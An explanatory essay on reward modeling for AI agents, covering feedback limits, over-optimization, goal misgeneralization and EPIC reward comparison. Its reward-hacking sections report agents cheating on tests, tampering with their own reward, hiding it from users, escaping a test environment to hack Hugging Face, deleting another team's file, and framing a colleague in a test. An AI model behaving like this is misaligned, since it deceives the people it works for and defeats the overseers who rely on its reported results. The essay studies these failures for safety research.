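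In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them. It solved 60% to 74% of the problems and scored 76% to 91% as a checker. Recursive reward modeling relies on this kind of advantage, yet two of the judges gained nothing from it because their critics were no better at checking than they were. An evaluation assistant therefore has to catch mistakes that the user would miss, and it can fail to do so even when checking answers is easier than producing them.

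The judge's own checking dropped most for gpt-oss. Without a critic, the judge had verified the answer itself in 82% of its correct verdicts, but with a critic it had done so in only 31%.

The size of the benefit depends on details such as the judge's instructions. Simpler instructions cut the first result in the table from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues also did not train any model on the improved verdicts, so they don't know whether better rewards would have led to a better agent. They recommend testing in advance whether a critic beats the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Developers can do this for programming problems by running the code, but it would be much harder for research plans.

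## The obstacles named in 2018 and the research proposed against them

Evaluation assistants can help only if reward modeling already works with one user and one agent. Leike and colleagues expected reward modeling to face five obstacles as tasks became harder. The user may not be able to provide enough feedback, or may give it on situations unlike the ones the agent later reaches. The agent may hack its reward, or do serious harm while still learning. The fifth obstacle, the reward–result gap, is that an agent may behave badly even when its reward model is right. The researchers did not know how severe these obstacles would be or whether anyone could overcome them.

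### Too little feedback, or feedback on the wrong situations

Users can judge only a small sample of possible situations, so a reward model has to generalize from their feedback. If they could give unlimited feedback on every situation, the model could store the right answers in a table. Suppose an agent answers a small company's email and the user has compared two thousand pairs of replies. The reward model has to use these comparisons to predict how good the user would find a reply to any other email. A model that generalizes better needs fewer comparisons from the user.

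Leike and colleagues thought that teaching an agent what a user wants might become easier as agents become more capable. An agent that does useful work in the world may already have learned about fairness, cooperation and what people are thinking, so the user would only have to show which of these concepts matter. But neural networks can also solve a task in ways that people would not expect, so they suspected that more labels alone might not be enough.

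Even a large amount of feedback can leave out important situations. Neural networks usually make good predictions only about inputs like the ones they trained on, but a reward model also has to be accurate off-policy, meaning about states the current agent has never visited. The agent has no reason to try good behavior that the reward model underrates, and it has a reason to start bad behavior that the model overrates. For example, if the user of the email agent has compared only replies to friendly customers, the reward model may give a high score to a cheerful apology that admits fault when the first legal threat arrives.

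This mismatch does more damage in the reward model than in the policy. Further training can at least partly repair a policy if the reward model is sound, as it did for the block-moving agent, but it reinforces the wrong behavior if the reward model is wrong. The researchers knew of no principled solution. In the meantime, developers could detect unfamiliar inputs and ask a person about them, or train on a range of situations wide enough to leave few unfamiliar.

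### Gaming and tampering

The 2018 proposal divides reward hacking into two problems. In reward gaming, the agent exploits an error in the reward function, as the racing boat did. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that produces the reward. For example, an email agent is gaming its reward if it writes very long apologies because it has discovered that its reward model overrates them. It is tampering if it edits the file that contains the user's judgments.

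An agent might game its reward model with the same kind of misleading input that fools image classifiers. It has less freedom than a researcher who can change any pixel, because it can only produce misleading observations through its own actions. The agent in Hero fooled its reward model by firing laser shots that looked as if they would hit but missed.

A better reward model would in principle solve reward gaming. Leike and colleagues called the question of whether this works in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

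Tampering means that the agent changes or bypasses the reward model, so a more accurate model would not solve it. The agent could interfere with the user's feedback, the observations that the reward model scores, the code that runs the model, or the memory that holds the reward. Developers would have to secure all of these. In the proposal's example, an agent playing the video game Super Mario World could in theory raise its score by running arbitrary code from inside the game. The researchers considered the known examples "somewhat contrived" and thought that tampering might not be a problem in practice if developers followed good software design principles.

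### Harm while the agent is learning

Reinforcement learning usually takes place in simulation, where mistakes do no harm because researchers can restart the program. In the real world, a robot can injure someone, a cooking agent can use a poisonous ingredient, and an assistant can send an email it should never send. An agent that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is bad by taking it, but it has to learn about dangers like these without experiencing them. It also has to stay safe when its surroundings change or when someone deliberately feeds it misleading inputs.

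Simulation is not always as safe as this suggests. In 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but the test environments were connected to the internet by mistake. The same mistake in a training environment could be just as harmful, and restarting the simulation would not undo the harm.

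### Getting more from the user's feedback

Leike and colleagues proposed ten approaches and matched each to the obstacles it might help with. They presented the approaches as directions to explore, without knowing which would work.

| Obstacle | Approaches that might help |
|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | Online feedback, existing data, hierarchical feedback, natural language, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |
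| Feedback on the wrong situations | Online feedback, natural language, uncertainty estimates, inductive bias |
| Reward hacking | Online feedback, off-policy feedback, model-based planning, side-constraints, adversarial training |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Off-policy feedback, model-based planning, side-constraints, adversarial training |

Online feedback keeps the reward model up to date with the situations the agent currently reaches, but the user has to look at the right moment. The researchers wanted the agent to take some responsibility for the timing by asking for feedback when it needed it.

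Uncertainty estimates can help identify which outputs the user should judge. Developers can get these estimates by training several reward models on the same feedback and checking how much they disagree. If five models give an email reply scores of 6, 7, 6, 7 and 6, the user can probably skip judging it. If the scores are 9, 2, −4, 7 and 1, the user's judgment would teach the models much more. When the models disagree this much, the agent could also ask a person what to do or choose a safer reply.

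More feedback doesn't remove every kind of uncertainty. For instance, the user may be undecided about jokes in business emails, and further comparisons would not change that. A good uncertainty estimate separates this from uncertainty due to lack of data. The methods available in 2018 could not reliably handle unfamiliar situations, and several models trained on the same feedback can also agree on a wrong answer.

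Existing data, such as books and videos, contains a lot of information about what people want. Developers could train on it without labels or pay people to annotate it. By the proposal's estimate, annotating every film longer than 40 minutes in the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours, would cost about $50 million, assuming each hour of film takes ten hours of work at $10 an hour.

Hierarchical feedback separates judgments about details from judgments about the whole. For a novel, the user could judge spelling and tone paragraph by paragraph, and plot and character over the entire book. If the agent has a similar structure, judgments of the plot can train the part that plans the story, so training doesn't require tracing a bad ending to particular words in a 100,000-word book.

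A user can tell the email agent in natural language never to promise a refund, a rule that might take many comparisons to convey. Such a sentence is hard to translate into training data for the reward model. Language might also help the reward model generalize, because people can often describe a new situation in familiar words. The user could also give the agent its instructions through a protected channel. An incoming email might contain an instruction to ignore the user, but the agent could recognize that it didn't come through that channel.

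The last approach in this group concerns a network's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalize in some ways rather than others. Networks designed for images treat a pattern much the same wherever it appears, so they do not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each part of an image. Reward models may also need specialized biases, because many networks extend trends in a straight line far beyond their training data. If replies with one apology were better than replies with none, and replies with two were better still, the network might predict an enormous reward for a reply with fifty.

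### Preventing bad behavior in advance

Online feedback can only correct what the agent has already done. With off-policy feedback, the user also judges behavior the agent has not produced. The user could think of dangers in advance, or a generative model could create hypothetical scenarios, an idea DeepMind researchers later tested. Leike and colleagues worried that generated videos might leave out important details or make no sense to people. They thought verbal descriptions might be more practical, since people also learn about disasters from stories. They list off-policy feedback only as a way to address reward hacking and unacceptable outcomes, although it seems just as relevant to the problem of feedback covering the wrong situations.

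Off-policy feedback is most useful if the agent plans ahead. In model-based planning, the agent learns a dynamics model, which predicts what follows from an action. It simulates several courses of action, scores the predicted outcomes with the reward model and picks the best. The email agent could then reject a disastrous reply without sending it, or ask the user about a reply it was considering. If the user's feedback changed the reward model, the agent could revise its plans without practicing in the real world again.

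Planning might also prevent some tampering. Suppose an agent that answers email could rewrite its reward code so that every future state scored 100. If the agent maximizes the reward it will receive, it should rewrite the code and stop answering email. If it instead scores each predicted future with its present reward model, a future full of unanswered email gets a score near zero, so rewriting the code is a bad plan. This argument depends on accurate predictions about situations the agent has never seen, and the agent can still exploit errors in its present reward model.

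Side-constraints block an action instead of discouraging it with a low reward. If sending a confidential file loses an agent 50 points but gives it access to a loophole worth 1 point at every later step, the agent comes out ahead after 51 steps, ignoring discounting, and the penalty fails. A side-constraint would block the action regardless of the reward that followed. Developers could train a model of forbidden actions with the same kind of feedback as a reward model, but the user would have to know which actions lead to harm, which is harder than recognizing harm in an outcome. In difficult domains, assistants trained by recursive reward modeling could help the user identify those actions.

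In adversarial training, a second agent searches for weaknesses in the reward model, or for the smallest change in the surroundings that would make the first agent do something unacceptable. Red teams similarly attack an organization's systems to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. The user reviews each failure and adds it to the training data. The researchers acknowledge that this could solve reward hacking but require more feedback than anyone can provide.

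### A research program on hidden scores

Leike and colleagues described the agenda as "shovel-ready". Researchers could start with games and simulated environments, hiding the score from the agent and simulating the user's feedback, as the Atari studies had done. They would first measure how serious each obstacle was, then test the ten approaches and move on to harder tasks.

To measure the first obstacle, researchers could train the same agent with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 simulated comparisons and see how the true score changes. To study unacceptable outcomes, they could declare some states of a game forbidden and count how often the agent enters them during training. Such experiments are cheap and easy to repeat, but because the user is simulated, they reveal little about exploits that work by misleading people.

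### Five routes to trust

Even if all of this research succeeded, people would need evidence that a particular agent was aligned. The proposal discusses five sources of evidence, starting with the agent's design. Besides keeping the reward model separate from the policy, developers could split the policy into a part that writes a readable plan and a part that carries it out, so that the user can approve the plan before the agent acts.

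Testing is another source. Developers can check the reward model and the policy on data they held back from training, in environments designed to reveal particular failures, or against an attacker who tries to provoke misbehavior. One test in the Atari study compared the learned reward with the true score over 1,000 steps. The Hero reward model did well, but a new agent trained on the frozen model learned the laser exploit. A reward model can therefore look accurate on one agent's behavior and fail when another agent optimizes it.

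The researchers also hoped for progress in interpretability, which means explaining in human terms what happens inside a network. Formal verification would go further by proving that a network has some property, such as never disabling its off switch. By 2018, verification methods could handle networks with more than a million parameters. But a proof needs an exact statement of the property. If that statement is itself a learned model, the proof is only as reliable as the model, and an agent trained to be easy to verify might learn to exploit the model's errors. The most ambitious proposal was to develop learning algorithms with theoretical guarantees, for example about how much data is enough. The researchers saw a "dire lack" of such guarantees for deep networks.

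They hoped this evidence could eventually take the form of safety certificates, which would convince a third party that a system is safe to trust. A certificate might be a score on secret tests held by someone other than the developer, or a proof that a computer can check. Developers could use certificates to show that they had followed regulations, and certificates might also reduce the competitive pressure to cut corners.

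The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the AI security startup Gray Swan, is fairly close to the secret tests. Gray Swan writes its own tests and publishes every model's results, but keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. But a good score is weak evidence of how a model will behave in situations the tests leave out. Anthropic writes that its pre-release audits did not indicate misalignment as severe as it later found in the cybersecurity incidents.

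### How much feedback pretrained models need

The hope that broadly knowledgeable systems would need less feedback has largely come true. Developers now train language models on huge amounts of text before anyone judges their answers, a use of existing data that the 2018 proposal suggested. A reward model built from such a language model starts with some ability to recognize an apology or a promise. The Atari reward models had to learn what was on the screen as well as which behavior was good, and the researchers used up to 6,800 comparisons for a single game.

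In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI turned pretrained GPT-3 language models into reward models for answers to a wide range of written instructions. The reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but beyond that, models of every size improved with more data. They therefore needed less than a third of the feedback used for one Atari game to start learning about a much broader set of tasks.

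Useful learning only began at 2,000 comparisons, and the main experiments used 90,000. Another model made these comparisons, with no careless answers, so people might have to provide more of them. Larger reward models learned faster after the 2,000-comparison threshold but did not need many fewer comparisons to reach it. Gao and his colleagues mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this.

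### Over-optimizing a reward model

Gao and colleagues mainly wanted to know how far developers can optimize against a reward model before the results get worse. They followed the 2018 research path but replaced the game score with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which represented the user's true preferences. They used its judgments to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against a small reward model and measured how highly the gold model rated them.

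They optimized using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which involves no further training. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to the same question, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the small reward model's score kept rising, a pattern called over-optimization.

To measure the amount of optimization, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from that of the original model. Write d for its square root. The gold scores then follow these formulas, with different values of α and β for each method:

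$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The number α describes the early improvement, and β describes how strongly further optimization offsets it. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). The KL divergence in this case is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can calculate the effect of choosing from more answers. The table uses made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

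| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers takes sixty times as much computation as choosing from 1,000 and gives a worse result. The researchers worked out their best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

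Random errors in the reward model do not explain the decline in the gold score. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. If an answer scores 2 points above average, its true quality is on average 1 point above average. Selecting for higher scores is then inefficient, but it still improves quality. A fall in the gold score requires another kind of error, such as a loophole that appears only among answers unlike those in the training data.

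Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimization. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no clear law for the effect of the number of comparisons. Developers therefore can't use the 2022 results to calculate how much feedback would make a given amount of optimization safe.

A common remedy is to penalize the agent for moving too far from the original model. In these experiments the penalty did no better than stopping training early, though this may depend on the settings. A language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimized no more than one with 1.2 billion. This is some evidence against the worry that stronger agents always exploit the flaws in a reward more, but the experiments compared only two model sizes, and neither model had tools or could change its surroundings.

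The researchers never updated the small reward models during optimization, so this was a more exact version of the frozen-model problem from Atari. Online feedback might have moved or removed the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 follow-up, found the same problem in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The quality of the language model's answers, as judged by GPT-4, also rose and then fell, and the formula for reinforcement learning described this accurately.

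### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Current agents work with files, programs and other agents, so they have many more ways to cheat. In December 2026, Gray Swan published the share of test runs in which an agent cheated while doing an ordinary task. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each version runs five times (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). The rates below for the two GPT models and the two Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan, and the others come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

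| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

The differences suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce reward hacking, but even the best model still cheats occasionally. The test also counts behavior other than gaming and tampering. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using.

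Results depend heavily on the task. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and a third cheated in the first round, before they could see any other agent's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. Online feedback differs because it changes the reward used in later training. But if agents can read each other's work, catching a cheat may also draw their attention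 to it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that reward hacking may lead to other misbehavior. Language models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the AI Security Institute with four openly available models (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They told the models about three ways to cheat on programming problems and explicitly asked them not to use these methods. All four models still learned to cheat under most training settings.

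The wider misbehavior was much less consistent. In another version of the experiment, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents describing the cheats. One of the resulting models misbehaved in an average of 12.8% of cases across six tests, but most of this came from one test, in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time. A version of that model trained without the opportunity to cheat also misbehaved somewhat more after training. In a third version of the experiment, one model misbehaved less after training than before. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* likewise describes a model that learned to cheat without becoming more broadly misaligned. Reward hacking can probably cause wider problems under some training conditions, but researchers do not yet know which ones.

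A related problem, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking, is harder to see in an agent's behavior. A reward-seeking model bases its actions on what it believes its grader will reward. Versions of several leading models saved during training reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization that worked on the same study, reports that reinforcement learning can increase this tendency. A reward-seeking agent may do exactly what its user wants as long as the grader is accurate, so neither the user nor the reward model has a reason to rate it poorly. It may misbehave only when it finds an error in the grader.

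Tampering looks less contrived than it did in 2018. An earlier experiment at Anthropic tested whether models that had learned simpler forms of gaming would then change their own reward. In one example, a model changed its training reward to always be 100 and did not tell the user. This case was somewhat artificial because the researchers had built a series of increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. In July 2026, however, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to InternetUA, they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Looking for answers is different from changing a reward, but the attack hit a real company's systems.

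The 2018 comment about good software design has held up better. Anthropic believes its cybersecurity incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But it also writes that monitoring models and reducing reward hacking become harder as models advance, and that models should behave well even when the other safeguards fail.

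## The reward–result gap

The fifth obstacle would remain even with a perfect reward model, because the agent still has to learn from it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike called this an obvious problem and said that many people were already trying to make reinforcement learning agents perform better.

Leike and colleagues (2018) define the reward–result gap more exactly, as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy. The recovered function is the one the agent seems to be optimizing.

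### Inferring a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behavior, whereas reinforcement learning uses a reward function to produce behavior. Researchers often use the inverse method to learn goals from human demonstrations. For example, if someone walks past two cafés to reach a third, they probably like the third one best. The definition of the reward–result gap applies the same reasoning to the agent's behavior.

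But behavior always fits more than one reward function, as Leike and colleagues point out later in the proposal. If every reward is zero, all policies are equally good, so a reward of zero is consistent with anything an agent does. They note that an observer can identify a person's reward function if the person is fully rational and the observer can choose a series of tasks for them. Developers can set their own agent as many tasks as they like, but an agent that has learned badly is not fully rational. If it heads left, it may be pursuing something on the left, or it may be pursuing something on the right badly. Without any assumption about the agent's rationality, an observer cannot infer its reward function from its behavior.

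### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot works in a corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, and always starts in cell 1. It earns 10 points for delivering a parcel to cell 9 and 1 point for taking litter to cell 0. Completing either task ends the attempt. The user also values the parcel ten times as much as the litter, so the reward is correct.

The litter is one step away and worth 1 point. The parcel takes eight steps, so with γ at 0.9 it is worth 10 × 0.9⁷, or 4.78. The best policy is to walk right.

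The robot begins by stepping left or right at random. From cell 1, it reaches cell 9 before cell 0 one time in nine. If it explores for ten attempts and then repeats whatever earned the most, there is a 31% chance that it never delivers a parcel while exploring and so goes left forever afterwards.

Now suppose an observer assumes that the robot's behavior is optimal and tries to work out its reward. Write a for the value of the left end and b for the value of the right end, with neither below zero. Going left from cell 1 is optimal if

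$$a \geq 0.478\,b$$

The robot's behavior does not fit the true rewards, 1 for litter and 10 for the other end, so there is clearly a gap. Its size depends on which of the fitting rewards the observer picks. The robot might care only about litter (1 and 0), value both ends equally and choose the nearer one (1 and 1), or value neither (0 and 0). Starting it in cell 8 would help, because a robot that valued both ends equally would then turn right, though rewards of 0 and 0 would still fit whichever way it turned.

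Regret, the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy, avoids this ambiguity. Here it is 4.78 − 1 = 3.78 points. But calculating it requires knowing the correct reward, and the number doesn't predict what the robot would do in a different corridor.

### Causes of the gap and the cost of shaping

Even an agent that makes the best possible decisions given its initial beliefs can fail because it explores too little, according to proofs that Leike and colleagues cite. They list several other causes of the gap. Rewards may be too rare, as in Montezuma's Revenge, or of the wrong size. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 doesn't change the best policy, but it can make a neural network's training unstable. Training can also stall because of badly chosen settings, and the agent may misbehave while it is still learning. After training, its surroundings may change, or an attacker may feed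 it misleading inputs.

The proposal matches three of its ten research approaches to the reward–result gap: adversarial training, uncertainty estimates and inductive bias. It also suggests tailoring the reward model to the agent's weaknesses, for example by steering the agent away from unsafe states.

Changing a reward to make it easier to learn from is known as reward shaping. One kind, potential shaping, never changes which policies are best. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

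$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the corridor, let the potential of each cell from 1 to 8 be its number, and let the potential at both ends be 0. The first step to the right now earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, while the step to the left earns 1 − 1 = 0, so the robot immediately gets a hint to go right. The total value of each route falls by 1, to 3.78 for the parcel and 0 for the litter, so walking right is still better by the same margin.

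Other kinds of shaping lack this guarantee. Suppose the designer instead adds 3 points for every step to the right and subtracts nothing for steps to the left. From cell 8, delivering the parcel is worth 13 points, but stepping back and forth between cells 7 and 8 forever is worth 14.2, so the agent earns more by looping than by finishing the task, as the racing boat did.

Shaping also weakens one of the proposal's main claims, that anyone who understands the reward model knows what the agent is optimizing for. Even potential shaping makes the rewards harder to interpret. In the shaped corridor, the final step with the parcel earns only 2 points, so a reader might conclude that the user mainly values the walking. With other kinds of shaping, the reward model may describe a different goal that happens to produce good behavior in one agent. A more capable agent might pursue that goal too well,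 so developers could no longer simply switch to a better agent.

Still, developers have good reasons to shape rewards. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) mentions earlier work showing that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a substitute reward. Developers could keep the user's goal in one model and add the shaping separately, so that they could inspect or remove the shaping. This would be difficult when users do the shaping themselves, because they often reward steps toward a goal as well as the goal.

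### Comparing rewards without training an agent

If an agent trained on a learned reward does badly, either the reward or the training could be at fault. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis, Leike and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to check the reward by itself. The Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance compares two reward functions directly. It treats them as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number, since neither changes the best policies in any environment with the same states, actions and discount factor γ.

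The first step removes the shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here S and S′ are random states, A is a random action, and 𝔼 is the average over them. Any potential that someone has added to the reward cancels out. The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

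$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. The main theorem concerns an agent that behaves optimally for a learned reward R_B when the true reward is R_A. Its regret is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

where ‖R_A‖₂ is the typical size of the true rewards. K is at least 1, and it grows when the sample contains too few of the transitions that optimal agents make.

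This bound is loose. Suppose every true reward is 1 or −1 and γ is 0.9. No policy can then have a regret above 20. Even when K is 1, the bound is below 20 only if the distance is below 0.125, which requires a correlation above about 0.97.

The distance was more useful in experiments. In a maze task, a reward model trained on simulated preference comparisons was about 0.07 from the true reward, and new agents trained on it did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Two rewards inferred by inverse reinforcement learning were 0.57 and 0.78 away, and new agents trained on them did badly. But the policies that had trained alongside those two rewards did well. Similarly, the frozen Hero reward model had misled only the new agent.

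Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward to defeat their measure. It matched the true reward except at one remote spot, where it was too high. The measured distance between the two rewards was only 0.00005 on transitions from an expert's routes, but about 0.4 on a mixture of expert and random movement. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that the first step evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values may be inaccurate. In the corridor, for instance, that step might use the learned reward for jumping from cell 1 to cell 8.

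EPIC can help show that a reward model is right if there is a true reward or a trusted substitute to compare it with. It can measure the reward–result gap only after someone chooses a reward that the agent seems to be optimizing. For the corridor robot, choosing values of 1 and 0 would give a different distance from the correct reward than choosing values of 1 and 1.

### Goal misgeneralization

Someone who knew the best possible score could notice the corridor robot's failure during training, but Langosco and colleagues demonstrated a failure that appears only after training. Their agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it starts on the left of each level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels, always with the coin at the far right, and learned to reach it reliably.

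The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent missed the coin much less often.

To find out what the agent was pursuing, the researchers made the wall at the end passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through, which fits "go right" better than "go to the wall". But the agent's critic, which estimates future reward, gave the highest value to positions just before the wall. The critic and the policy had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so it is unclear which one counts as the agent's goal.

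This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes another case in which the reward is correct but the agent follows an "anti-expert" that does the task wrongly.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from incompetence by asking whether a goal explains the agent's movements better than a fixed set of reactions. In a small grid, they calculated a 99.99% probability that an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, but 7% for one that wandered at random after its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

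They equate the goal an agent appears to pursue with what Leike and his colleagues had in mind in 2018. The reward–result gap is broader, though, because it also covers agents that simply fail, and the corridor robot, whose surroundings never changed.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using predictions of its actions' effects. Better predictions should make the agent more competent, but if it plans with a biased reward model, it will also pursue the wrong goal more competently. Progress in reinforcement learning, which Leike mentioned in 2019, may therefore close one part of the gap and widen another.

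### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

An agent's unintended goals can be consistent. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors in mazes. Many of the agents were trained on one object and then another. Brown and Young tested every agent with 276 pairs of objects and gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. With enough tests, an observer can therefore recover something close to a reward function.

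Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, so later training may not remove an unwanted goal. Shape usually mattered more than color. But in one of Langosco's mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It seems hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a possible remedy. Suppose a mouse should find cheese, which is in the top-left corner in 99% of its training mazes. If ignoring the cheese loses at most 1 point in the other mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner scores within 0.01 of the best average, and ordinary training might stop at that policy. Under minimax regret, an opponent picks the mazes in which the mouse loses the most, so the same habit can lose a full point.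 The researchers proved that a policy close enough to optimal by this standard cannot misgeneralize in any of the available mazes. Existing methods only approximate the standard, and in experiments they reduced misgeneralization but did not always prevent it.

The proof assumes the reward is also correct in the unusual mazes, where a learned reward model is likely to be least reliable.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced a similar failure in a language model. They first taught it to answer as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, and Bob did the opposite. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labeled A. Accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero.

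In another version, the labels were years. After training on tasks from 2025, the model still performed poorly on tasks from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 did not help with 2027. Online feedback could fail in the same way if it corrected an agent's current behavior but not its later behavior. The researchers deliberately built in these tendencies, so the experiments show that such failures are possible but not how often they arise in ordinary training.

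In the 2019 interview, Leike was also asked about mesa-optimizers, trained models that run their own optimization process, possibly toward a different objective from the one they were trained on. He called them an open question and thought it would be valuable to see one emerge unexpectedly from training. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments do not demonstrate this, because an agent can pursue the wrong goal without an internal optimization process. The model trained to answer as Alice and Bob does not demonstrate it either, because its designers deliberately trained the behavior into it.

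## 2019–2022: robots, tampering tests and interactive agents at DeepMind

In a December 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, a year after the proposal, Jan Leike said that recursive reward modeling was still "only in the idea stage". His team at DeepMind first wanted to know how well reward modeling works in a single step. He expected the team to turn to recursion when it was running out of tasks that people could judge directly, or when it found a feasible task whose evaluation had to be split into parts.

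It was hard to find a suitable task for testing recursive reward modeling. The task had to be too difficult for a person to judge without help from AI assistants, but easy enough for the agents of 2019 to learn. Designing a computer chip was too hard for those agents, and a person can judge play in most Atari games without help.

### The chess test

Researchers could get around this by making an easy task artificially hard. Leike's example was to train a chess agent while pretending that no program can tell who has won. A person has to judge from the board whether it is checkmate, meaning that the king is under attack and no legal move can save it. A professional sees this quickly, but someone who knows little more than the rules takes longer. An evaluation assistant could color the squares under threat. The person would see at once whether the king is on a colored square and whether it can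 move to an uncolored one, and would only have to check whether another piece could block or capture the attacker.

Leike did not think the experiment would teach the team much. Computers already play chess well, so the result would not look impressive. Coloring squares and playing chess are also separate tasks, and researchers could use ordinary reward modeling for each. Combining them would add some mislabeled positions, but he thought their effect was easier to study on its own.

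He was probably right about occasional mislabeling. But two separate experiments would leave out the person using the assistant's help, who might stop looking at the board and trust the colors, as some language-model judges later trusted a critic's opinion. A chess test could have measured this easily, since every position has a known right answer.

### Robots and reward sketches

Leike expected reward modeling to become popular in robotics, because real-world tasks have no built-in score. At DeepMind, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues had already used it to train a real robot arm to lift a green object, stack a green object on a red one, or pick up a cloth (*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, 2019).

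The annotator drew a curve under a video of the arm instead of comparing clips. The curve's height, from 0 to 1, showed how close the robot was to finishing the task at each moment, and a curve in the green band at the top meant that it had finished. In a stacking video, the curve might rise as the gripper closes on the green block, fall when the block slips, and reach the green band once the block rests on the red one. One person could annotate hundreds of frames a minute this way.

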